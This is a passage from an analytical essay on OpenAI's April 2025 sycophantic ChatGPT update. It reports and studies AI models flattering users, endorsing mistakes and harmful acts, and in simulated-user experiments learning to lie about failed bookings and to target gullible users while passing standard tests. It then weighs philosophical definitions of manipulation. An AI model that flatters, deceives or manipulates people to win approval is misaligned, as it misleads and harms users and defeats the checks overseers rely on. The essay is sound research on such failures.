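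Lambert's main argument against a plan is that people who train models' behaviour at the leading laboratories have told him that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, found that by April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for OpenAI's product team. Both reports can be true, because different people train a model and decide whether to release it. A researcher who never thought about retention could build several versions, and a product team could then choose the one that brought people back most often, without anyone wanting the model to flatter users.

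### How the update got through OpenAI's checks

OpenAI started with many candidate versions. Staff narrowed these to a handful that scored highest on evaluations of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested them with some users. The April update performed best in those tests.

OpenAI ran several checks on a candidate model before release, and they shared roughly the same gap, which was sycophancy towards ordinary users. The offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results "generally looked good". The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, not cases like someone asking for an opinion on their bad business plan. OpenAI also tracked deception and false statements, though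 mainly to follow progress over time, and it reserved testing by deliberate attack for the most advanced models and risky new products.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, even though the company's Model Spec instructed the model to avoid it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but was not using that research in its launch decisions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

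Only the vibe check picked up the problem, and sources differ on how clearly it did. OpenAI wrote that nobody had "explicitly flagged" sycophancy in hands-on testing, that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and that some found the model's behaviour "slightly off". Three employees told the journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. The journalists place this before the launch decision. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI meant that no one had formally objected. If the employees are right, the people who chose to launch could have known specifically that the problem was sycophancy.

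OpenAI had other warnings. In March, Altman and other leaders received a run of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The previous autumn, OpenAI and MIT had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people recruited to use it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't establish that heavy use made people worse off, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more, but it was still a reason to be careful about treating more frequent use as a good sign.

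OpenAI describes the final decision as a choice between good metrics and "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the model "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later said this was the wrong call. Lambert is fairly sympathetic, estimating that a release involves on the order of hundreds of signals and saying he thinks researchers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. A company that stopped every release because a few experts disliked the model's tone would release few models.

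The purpose of the vibe check weakens that defence. OpenAI describes it as a way to catch problems that "automated evals or A/B tests might miss". The check existed for cases like this one, in which testers complained while the other measures looked fine, so the good results on those measures were a poor reason to overrule it.

### Approval at both stages

User approval shaped the April update twice. During training, the thumbs signal raised the score of answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. At release, OpenAI chose among the finished candidates partly by how users reacted in the A/B test. The evidence is stronger for the release stage, because OpenAI admits that positive signals from users decided the launch, and four employees described the test results. For the training stage, there is only OpenAI's description, without a published experiment to support it.

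The A/B test was a poor check because it rewarded some of the same reactions as the thumbs signal. OpenAI's earlier filter may have added to the problem by keeping only the candidates with top scores for intelligence and safety. Those candidates probably differed more in manner than in ability, so users' preferences would have depended mainly on manner.

Return visits were supposed to guard against shallow approval. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokeswoman, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks them as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Turley said on the podcast that the company doesn't optimize for time spent. He considers long-term retention a sign of value, because someone who returns after three months must have got something out of ChatGPT. His argument is reasonable, but the test that favoured the April update counted daily returns, which are as hard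 to interpret as a thumbs-up. The trial can hardly have run for three months, since the March version was only about four weeks old when the April update replaced it.

### Why trial users liked what the public mocked

OpenAI's test users preferred the update, yet within two days of the full release people were making jokes about it. One possible reason is that an average can improve even when a few answers get much worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that the update made 95 answers in every 100 better by one point each and five worse by ten points each. The total gain is 45 points, so the trial favours the update, but all the screenshots people shared would come from those five answers. OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. Lambert wonders whether the update was a far better assistant for most conversations and useless only for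 personal reflection and debate.

The appeal of flattery also fades. A journalist writing in Fortune (2025) described asking ChatGPT for feedback on outlines and hearing that the material was "amazing" and "a game-changer". The praise felt good at first, but the journalist began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever point out a second-rate idea. A click in the first few days would have counted as approval of answers that the journalist later stopped trusting. This is the most natural reading of the remark about short-term feedback in OpenAI's first post. The article also cites research in which people say they want accurate information from chatbots, although accuracy is not all they want.

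Users also read a compliment differently once they have seen other people's answers. Someone in an A/B test who is told they are unusually perceptive can't tell that the model is saying the same to thousands of others, so the compliment sounds like a judgement about them. Once people compared screenshots, they could see that the praise was a formula, and some began baiting the model for fun. An X user quoted in To Vima asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT replied that they might be "closer to that than you realize".

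The users who objected may not have been typical. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated the update, and Chen said on the podcast that only a small fraction of power users had flagged the problem, while most users had not noticed. Chen was defending the company's record, but his claim fits the trial results. If he is right, the A/B test may have measured the average user's reaction quite accurately.

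The users who complained were the ones who could tell that the praise was excessive, so their complaints are not reassuring. Someone who believed the praise had no reason to complain, and a person whose delusion the model had just endorsed was more likely to click thumbs-up than thumbs-down.

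## Checking the explanation against controlled experiments

OpenAI published no experiment to back its account of the April update, so outsiders have to check it against experiments on other models. Several groups have trained models on human approval and measured what changed. Their results can show whether a signal like ChatGPT's thumbs ratings can make a model flatter people or do worse, but not that it did so in April, because nobody outside OpenAI has published a test using ChatGPT's own ratings.

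### Whether people approve of agreeable answers

OpenAI's explanation assumes that users tend to click thumbs-up on answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Anthropic researchers, looked for this tendency in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's own training data. Crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being picked. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors, but no single feature shifted the chance by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers had an advantage too.

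They also tested 266 misconceptions, comparing a convincing endorsement of each mistake with a bare correction and with a correction that explained itself. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers had chosen each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers also preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, but they were probably better judges than a user would be, because they did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves.

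Later work suggests that the general preference for agreement is weak. Because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to judge both how far an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched human judgements on about 92 per cent of test cases. In the Anthropic data, the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a set of judgements by people in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

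The averages do not show the cases that matter most here, in which the user had made a moral or interpersonal claim that the grader considered invalid. In Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to their own questions as ChatGPT's users do, the more agreeable answer won these cases by 23.4 points. In the Anthropic data it won them by 3.4 points, and in Community Alignment the less agreeable answer did slightly better.

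This fits Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) make a similar conjecture but have not tested it. They reason that a rater who shares the user's mistake will reward an answer that repeats it. Chatbot Arena also differs from the other two datasets in its questions and models, so the difference in results may not be due to the judges.

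### What optimizing for approval does to a model

Even if people's choices lean only slightly towards agreement, training might exaggerate that lean. Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they tested this. They used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, a technique called best-of-N sampling. As the number of answers increased, the chosen ones became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about poems, and its feedback depended more on whether the user liked the text.

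Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for why reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model either more or less likely to agree with a mistaken user. They show that the direction depends on the answers the model already gives. Training makes agreement more common if the model's agreeing answers tend to score higher than its correcting answers, and rarer if the correcting answers score higher.

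A simplified case shows the size of the effect. Suppose every agreeing answer to a question scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and every correcting answer scores *r*<sub>C</sub>, and let *λ* be the strength of the penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one. Fully optimized training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by

e<sup>(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>C</sub>) / *λ*</sup>

In an invented example, a model agrees with a mistaken user 20 times in 100, and agreeing scores 0.5 more than correcting. With the penalty *λ* at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 2.7, so the model agrees about 40 times in 100. Halving the penalty raises that to about 65. If correcting scores 0.5 more instead, agreement falls to about 8 in 100 at the original penalty. The training that raised agreement from 20 to 40 in 100 would leave a model that started at 1 in 100 below 3 in 100. So it matters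 that the March version was already sycophantic, because the same click-based signal would probably have done less to a model that rarely flattered anyone.

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief to each, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per question. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers used best-of-N sampling on a different model, sampling more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

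This is good evidence for the mechanism and makes Sharma's mixed results less puzzling. But all the questions had right answers, whereas the April complaints were mostly about praise, encouragement and advice. The mathematics also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization.

### Training on real users' reactions

The closest published match to the thumbs signal comes from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would put a heart on an answer. The reward model learned from reactions to single answers rather than comparisons, as Lambert thinks OpenAI's did. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with the same reward weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but a different weight for predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). They gave the versions to randomly chosen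 users, with at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Users put hearts on only about one answer in a thousand, so a 28 per cent rise means roughly 280 more hearts per million answers. The 9.7 per cent rise is less certain, with an error range from under 1 per cent to about 19 per cent. The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model trained on the choices of expert annotators.

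The A/B test ranked the three versions in the reverse order of their helpfulness scores. A company that released the version users reacted to best would have released the least helpful one. This is the weakness described in Section 3, and here it occurred with real users.

The added "byes" show how training can teach a model a habit nobody wanted. Users often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. OpenAI's in-house testers, by contrast, complained that the April update was too eager to keep the conversation going. The habits a model learns from clicks seem to depend heavily on when people click.

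Other effects look more like those of the April update. The heart-trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. One answer that the reward model scored highly told the user to "know you're loved". The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples, with little success, and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

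Han and colleagues' experiment shows that a weight of 0.3 on users' reactions, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, was enough to change a model's manner and reduce its measured helpfulness. They did not measure sycophancy, so the experiment doesn't show that the model endorsed more bad ideas. Hearts are also probably a more emotional signal than thumbs, and the experiment's training data had no equivalent of a thumbs-down.

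The researchers also tested whether learning from single answers makes a reward model worse. They kept one answer at random from each of Anthropic's pairs and labelled it good or bad according to whether people had preferred it. A reward model trained on these answers was only about 3 per cent less accurate at predicting people's choices. But the random selection made every question equally likely to come with a good or a bad label, which isn't true of real clicks. The test therefore doesn't rule out the problem raised earlier, that people sharing poems may click more generously than people fixing code.

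### Training on simulated users

Training a chatbot on real people's approval of dangerous advice would be unethical, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. An AI model played each user and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on those reactions in four settings: a therapy-style chat, a booking service, advice on risky decisions, and political questions.

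The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds in every setting. In the therapy chats, where the simulated users wanted support for a harmful urge, it came to encourage drug use, violence and theft. In the advice setting, it left out the bad consequences of the risky choice. When a booking failed, it learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded, because the user could not see the error. It agreed with political views, however extreme. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

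All the simulated users in those runs rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users rewarding them. The model learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving the rest appropriate advice, because this combination earned the highest score. The researchers chose the 2 per cent figure for the simulation, and nobody knows what share of ChatGPT's users would reward such answers.

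Two safeguards worked poorly. The researchers mixed in ordinary safety-training examples, which made up as much as 75 per cent of the data, but the model still learned much of the harmful behaviour. Before training, they also had a second AI model remove conversations it judged harmful. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch.

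Standard tests did not reliably catch the problem either. On the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues, the harmful models often scored no worse than before training, and adding safety examples improved their scores without removing the harm. A general sycophancy test might miss behaviour aimed at a few users. As far as anyone can tell, the April flattery was not targeted in this way. It reached people who were joking, reporters and OpenAI's own testers, so a fairly simple test would probably have caught it.

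The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified encouraging a harmful act as good for the user, although the training had rewarded only the user's reaction. Williams and colleagues warn that such written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answers.

These experiments show that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback can lead a model to endorse dangerous decisions, but they are weaker evidence of how likely that is in practice. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harmful answers, and they admit that the advice setting is unrealistic. Except in the runs with safeguards, nothing competed with the users' reactions, whereas in OpenAI's training the primary reward signal did. Han and colleagues used real users and competing rewards, but they did not test for dangerous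 advice.

### How much comes from earlier training

Some researchers now doubt that approval is the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models, SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Three tests measured whether a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, sided with the user on matters of opinion, or excessively validated people asking for personal advice.

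Most of the sycophancy was there before the models learned from people's preferences. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's score was already at least 92 per cent of its score after preference training. On the advice test, sycophancy rose from 41–53 per cent in the pre-trained models to 74–84 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. One of the largest later increases, 11.7 points on the opinion test for OLMo 3, came from a final stage that rewarded answers a computer could check.

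This weakens the suggestion in Section 3 that users' choices between pairs of answers caused the flattery in the March version. The example answers OpenAI used for supervised fine-tuning are at least as plausible a cause. However, Yang and colleagues note that other AI models wrote many of the example answers in their three models' training data. Those other models had probably learned from people's preferences themselves, so people's approval may have influenced the three models indirectly.

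We can learn much less from their results about the April increase. All three models learned from prepared pairs of answers rather than live users' clicks, so the study didn't test what happens when a developer adds a click-based reward to an already sycophantic model. In all three models' preference data, the winning answers also scored higher on average than the losing ones on an internal measure of sycophancy, so preference training could have amplified sycophancy, though it often didn't.

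The way researchers measure sycophancy may explain part of the disagreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares 13 versions of models from before and after post-training and identifies a flaw in counting how often a model changes its answer when the user disagrees. The count depends on both how strongly the user's opinion pulls the model and how firmly the model held its answer, and post-training changes the firmness far more. A model could therefore change its answer less often after training even though users' opinions pulled it just as strongly.

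Sycophancy tests also miss answers that favour nobody's opinion but still disregard the truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made without regard to whether they are true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, a bullshitter can ignore it. The study introduces a Bullshit Index to measure this indifference in language models, and describes four forms it can take: empty rhetoric, misleading statements that are technically true, vague wording and unverified claims. Across several datasets, including 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of AI assistant, the researchers found that RLHF made models significantly more indifferent to the truth.

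That result and Yang's can both be right, because a model can become more careless about truth without agreeing with users more often. The April screenshots also fit indifference better than agreement. The generous IQ estimate, for example, didn't repeat any belief the user had stated.

### What flattering answers do to people's judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured what happened to real users' beliefs, which none of the training experiments did. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the user described deception or something illegal. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in total, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and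 repair it.

An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on the models and two of the experiments. The researchers used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had decided that they were. The models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of these posts on average. They also endorsed 47 per cent of a separate set of statements about harmful or irresponsible actions.

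In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute and then read either an AI reply that sided with the person in the wrong or one that agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Participants gave all ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Difference between sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI | Reading about a dispute | Discussing their own conflict |
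|---|---|---|
| How far in the right they felt | +2.04 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points | −0.49 points |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In its A/B test, OpenAI counted similar reactions in the April update's favour, and here the answers that produced them also made people surer of themselves. The effects persisted when the researchers controlled for participants' personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. Williams's simulation divides users into a gullible minority and everyone else, but in Cheng's experiments people in general were susceptible, though to a milder influence.

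The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider their point of view. This suggests that a reply might make someone surer of their position by leaving out facts that count against it, even if it says nothing false.

The two experiments compared a flattering AI with one that did not flatter, and neither included a group that didn't talk to an AI. Some of the gap may therefore come from candid replies making people less sure, as good advice sometimes should. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not what they did. They chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, so the results can't be extended to someone who has stopped taking medication. The figure for how often people endorse an action comes partly from popular Reddit replies, which are probably harsher than what most people's friends would say.

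### How far the evidence reaches the April update

OpenAI's explanation of the flattery now has good outside support. Users tend to rate flattering answers higher, reward models trained on people's choices sometimes favour agreeing with a mistaken user, and Han and colleagues found that adding real users' reactions to a model's reward signals made it gushier. A signal like the thumbs ratings could therefore have made the April update flatter people more without anyone planning it.

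The experiments give weaker support for the more dangerous behaviour. The evidence that training on clicks can lead a model to encourage harmful acts comes from simulated users whom researchers had set up to reward that encouragement. None of the experiments tested whether such training makes a model fuel anger or reinforce sadness, both of which OpenAI says the update did. Fuelling anger may be a form of agreement, since validating an angry person's account of a quarrel tends to keep them angry, but this is an inference.

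The experiments also don't show that the thumbs signal was necessary. OpenAI listed better use of memory among the changes in the update, and memory can make a model more sycophantic without any new reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same messages with and without a user profile placed just before them, and the profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A past conversation revealing a user's personality also raised it, even when the conversation belonged to someone else, while a long stretch of impersonal text slightly lowered it. The increase from the profiles is larger than the average 4.2 points that Yang and colleagues found in the cases where preference training raised sycophancy, but the profiles were artificial and the tests differ, so the comparison is rough.

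OpenAI also listed fresher data among its changes, and this deserves more suspicion than it has had. OpenAI did not say at which stage of training it used the new data. If some of it was example answers for supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI used that part at the stage where Yang and colleagues found some of the largest increases in sycophancy.

The primary reward signal may also have contributed. In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge score a small Llama model's answers for values such as supportiveness and empathy, which they had picked as likely to favour sycophancy. Training with instructions that emphasized these values produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training with instructions that played them down. With randomly chosen values, emphasis sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. If OpenAI's primary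 reward signal included a judge instructed to reward warmth, it could also have pushed the model towards agreement, and removing the thumbs signal would not have stopped that.

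## Choosing a test of manipulation that does not need intent

Whether flattery that nobody planned is manipulation depends on the definition, and philosophers have proposed several that give different verdicts on the same behaviour.

The differences are easier to see in the example of a furniture salesman who tells every customer that they have wonderful taste. He has no opinion about anyone's taste and has never tried to form one. He praises customers because he has noticed that they buy more sofas when he does.

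### Tests of purpose and concealment

Some definitions of manipulation depend on what the manipulator is trying to do to the other person's mind. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defined a manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and a person's attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. The ideals are the influencer's own, so he acts manipulatively if he tries to lead someone into a state of mind that he himself thinks is faulty.

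A salesman who thinks a customer's taste is dreadful and wants her to believe the opposite is clearly a manipulator under this test. It is less clear how the test applies to the furniture salesman, who would be just as happy if every compliment were true. He might still count as a manipulator if he hopes that pride will distract the customer from the price. But if he knows only that praise sells sofas, and has never wondered why, he isn't trying to make anyone's state of mind faulty.

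In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) objects that Noggle overlooks manipulation meant to benefit the person being manipulated. One of his cases is a doctor who words the odds of a treatment to steer a severely depressed patient towards the decision that fits the patient's own considered judgement. Gorin counts this as manipulation, though the doctor is trying to help the patient choose well. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk also asks whether a manipulator aims to produce a faulty state of mind or simply a particular one. The furniture salesman, for example, just wants customers to feel like buying.

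*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) instead defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not conscious of and could not easily become aware of. It defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. A customer who takes the salesman's compliment as his sincere opinion fits the general definition well, because she doesn't know the compliment is a technique.

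Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that plenty of manipulation is not hidden. In one case he borrows, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father tells her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. She sees exactly what he is doing but cancels anyway. In another, Zaire, a marketing expert, knows why she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products, yet begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

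His other objection is that the definition makes manipulation depend on what the customer notices rather than on what the salesman does. If she overhears him praising the next person's taste, his influence is no longer hidden, so by this definition he has stopped manipulating her, although he has done nothing differently. The definition also suggests the wrong remedy, teaching customers to be more suspicious instead of changing how the shop sells. Its defenders could say that an *attempt* to hide the influence is enough, but Susser and colleagues reject that, and it would make the definition depend on intent again.

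### Tests of whether the influence follows reasons

Many philosophers have held that manipulation must either bypass a person's reason or damage it. Gorin rejects this view with a case he calls Trust Me. A man plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To win your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments. Then he has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. You reasoned well throughout, and everything he told you justified your trust. If you later read about his plan in his journal, you would be right to think he had been manipulating you.

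Gorin's explanation starts from Claudia Mills's remark that a manipulator is interested in reasons as "causal levers". Mills pointed out that a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Gorin adds that the reverse is also true, so someone who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work best. In his later work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons".

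Influence tracks reasons when it varies with them. The salesman's praise would track reasons if it faded when a customer chose something hideous or far too big for her flat. It never fades, so he manipulates even a customer with excellent taste. Noggle has since moved closer to this position. His 2025 account treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and according to the Stanford article, he suggests the account could also be stated in terms of tracking reasons.

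Gorin's word "deliberately" is a problem for a case in which nobody is known to have meant any harm. Klenk's account, the reason-indifference account, asks for less. In his 2022 paper, someone *M* aims to manipulate a person *S* if and only if two conditions hold:

- (a) *M* aims for *S* to do, think or feel some particular thing, *b*, by means of some method, *m*.
- (b) *M* disregards whether *m* shows *S* any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling *b*.

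For the aim in condition (a), it is enough, for example, that *M* wants *S*, a customer, to buy a sofa and praises her to get her to do so. *M* does not have to want *S* to be harmed, deceived or wrong.

Condition (b) concerns the method, so *M* can meet it while caring deeply about *S*. Klenk's example is parents of young children. They know that a child has good reasons to do what they ask, but they choose whatever method will get the child to do it, because the child doesn't yet grasp those reasons well. Klenk counts this as manipulation and suspects that it is often permissible. Similarly, the salesman might sincerely believe that everyone who enters the shop needs a new sofa and still be indifferent to whether his praise helps them see that.

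According to Klenk, a typical manipulator is thinking, perhaps not consciously, something like "I would have chosen this method even if it had not shown you your reasons". A practical test is therefore to ask whether the influencer would have chosen the same method if it had not revealed those reasons. Klenk tries this on notifications from Headspace, a meditation app, but seems to make a slip. He says the notifications are manipulative if the answer is "no", but his definition requires "yes", because designers are indifferent if they would have sent the messages anyway.

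In the 2022 paper, the manipulator still chose a method intentionally. In the blog post *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) replaced intention with function. On this account, an influence is a candidate for manipulation if its effect on people explains why it is there, whether or not anyone intended that effect. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of keeping subscribers, and YouTube's "watch next" recommendations have the function of keeping people watching. Such an influence is manipulative if the purpose of revealing reasons does not explain why that method is used.

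Suppose the shop replaces the salesman with a screen by the door. The screen tries hundreds of greetings and keeps the ones that are followed by the most sales. After a month it greets everyone with "You have wonderful taste." No employee wrote the line or decided to flatter anyone, but the screen uses it because it helped sell sofas. Under the 2024 version of Klenk's account, the screen manipulates customers just as the salesman did.

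### How indifference to reasons differs from indifference to truth

Klenk's manipulator resembles Frankfurt's bullshitter, who is indifferent to truth. The salesman is both a manipulator and a bullshitter, because he doesn't care whether his compliments are true or whether they help anyone choose a sofa.

Someone can care about the truth and still be indifferent to reasons, though. Suppose a second salesman finds that customers in his area distrust compliments and respond to facts. He recites the length of the guarantee and the results of the fire-safety test, and he checks every figure because a mistake would lose him sales. Frankfurt's description doesn't fit him, since he takes care over the truth, but Klenk's does if he would go back to compliments as soon as they sold more. Similarly, a politician in one of Gorin's cases gives voters sound arguments only because she expects them to win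 her the election.

So counting false or careless statements would be an incomplete test of manipulation. It would miss an influencer who makes only true statements but selects them for their effect. It could also wrongly flag people who are not trying to get anyone to do anything, such as a bored traveller inventing facts to pass the time.

### Tests made with machines in mind

The Stanford article describes a platform much like the screen in the shop. An algorithm tries out different content and notifications and keeps those that increase some behaviour, ending up with tactics that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One response is to deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone, because it has no intentions. According to the article, *Manipulative Machines* (Pepp, Sterken and colleagues, 2022) takes the middle position that manipulation in the fullest sense requires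 intent, but machines can manipulate in a looser sense.

That is a reasonable description of how people talk, but it doesn't distinguish machines that manipulate in the looser sense from those that merely influence people. A company could also accept the verdict but dismiss its importance by saying that its product had manipulated people only in the looser sense.

Micah Carroll, who worked on the experiments with simulated users, addressed that gap with colleagues in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). They identify four things that definitions of manipulation tend to depend on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Their own definition leaves out only harm. A system is manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. The words "as if" avoid the dispute about whether a model has intentions. But the definition still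 requires covertness, so Klenk's objection to requiring hidden influence applies to it too, because the screen in the shop would no longer count as manipulative once a local newspaper explained how it worked.

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) defines manipulation and deception by their effect on people, without reference to the system's mental states. An AI statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, meaning with all the relevant information and enough time to think. It is deceptive if it leads them away from the beliefs they would endorse under those conditions. Tarsney ignores mental states for the practical reason that a model able to talk people into buying a harmful product is dangerous whatever is happening "inside its head".

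Tarsney judges people's choices by what they themselves would endorse because he wants his definition to rule out paternalism. If the standard were what people objectively ought to do, a model could satisfy it by hiding evidence about vaccine side effects so that people came to the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. He also wants to test endorsement under conditions that researchers could create. For example, they could give the customer the sofa's dimensions, its price elsewhere and the fact that the salesman praises everyone, let her think for a week, and ask whether she still wants it.

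### Comparing the verdicts

The tests differ most clearly when the salesman treats three customers the same way. The first believes his praise, buys a sofa and regrets it. The second sees through the praise, but it still makes her proud enough to buy the sofa, and she regrets it too. The third believes the praise and buys the sofa, but it suits her so well that she would have chosen it after a week's thought.

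| Did he manipulate her? | Believes him, regrets the sofa | Sees through him, regrets the sofa | Believes him, sofa suits her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle (1996) | Only if he wanted her to misjudge | Only if he wanted her to misjudge | Only if he wanted her to misjudge |
| Susser and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gorin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Klenk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tarsney | Yes | Yes | No |

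Gorin's and Klenk's tests give the same result for the salesman but can differ for the screen by the door. Gorin's test requires the failure to track reasons to be deliberate, and the screen does not deliberate, but the later version of Klenk's test covers the screen.

Tarsney's test has an advantage over Klenk's because it measures what people care about most, whether they ended up making the wrong choice. But it is too sensitive to luck to be a good test of manipulation. Under it, the salesman is not manipulative whenever the sofa happens to suit, yet a scrupulous shop assistant who passed on a manufacturer's mistake about a sofa's width would count as manipulative. Tarsney can accept that result, since he is proposing a stricter standard for AI than people apply to one another. He points out that machines can produce misleading material in huge quantities, and that people cannot rely on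 their ordinary understanding of human psychology to see through it. But because the test treats an honest mistake and a sales technique alike, it cannot settle whether something was an engineering mistake or manipulation.

The 2024 version of Klenk's test is the best of these for judging an influence that nobody is known to have intended. It doesn't require a view on whether a machine has a mind, it doesn't depend on how alert the victim was, and it separates methods that look the same but exist for different reasons. It is also closer to ordinary judgements about people than it may seem. The Stanford article quotes Marcia Baron's view that manipulation needs only the aim of getting someone to do what one wants and "recklessness" about how one does it. In Kate Manne's example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, which makes them feel guilty. Joan can be manipulating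 them without consciously intending to.

### Does the indifference account count too much?

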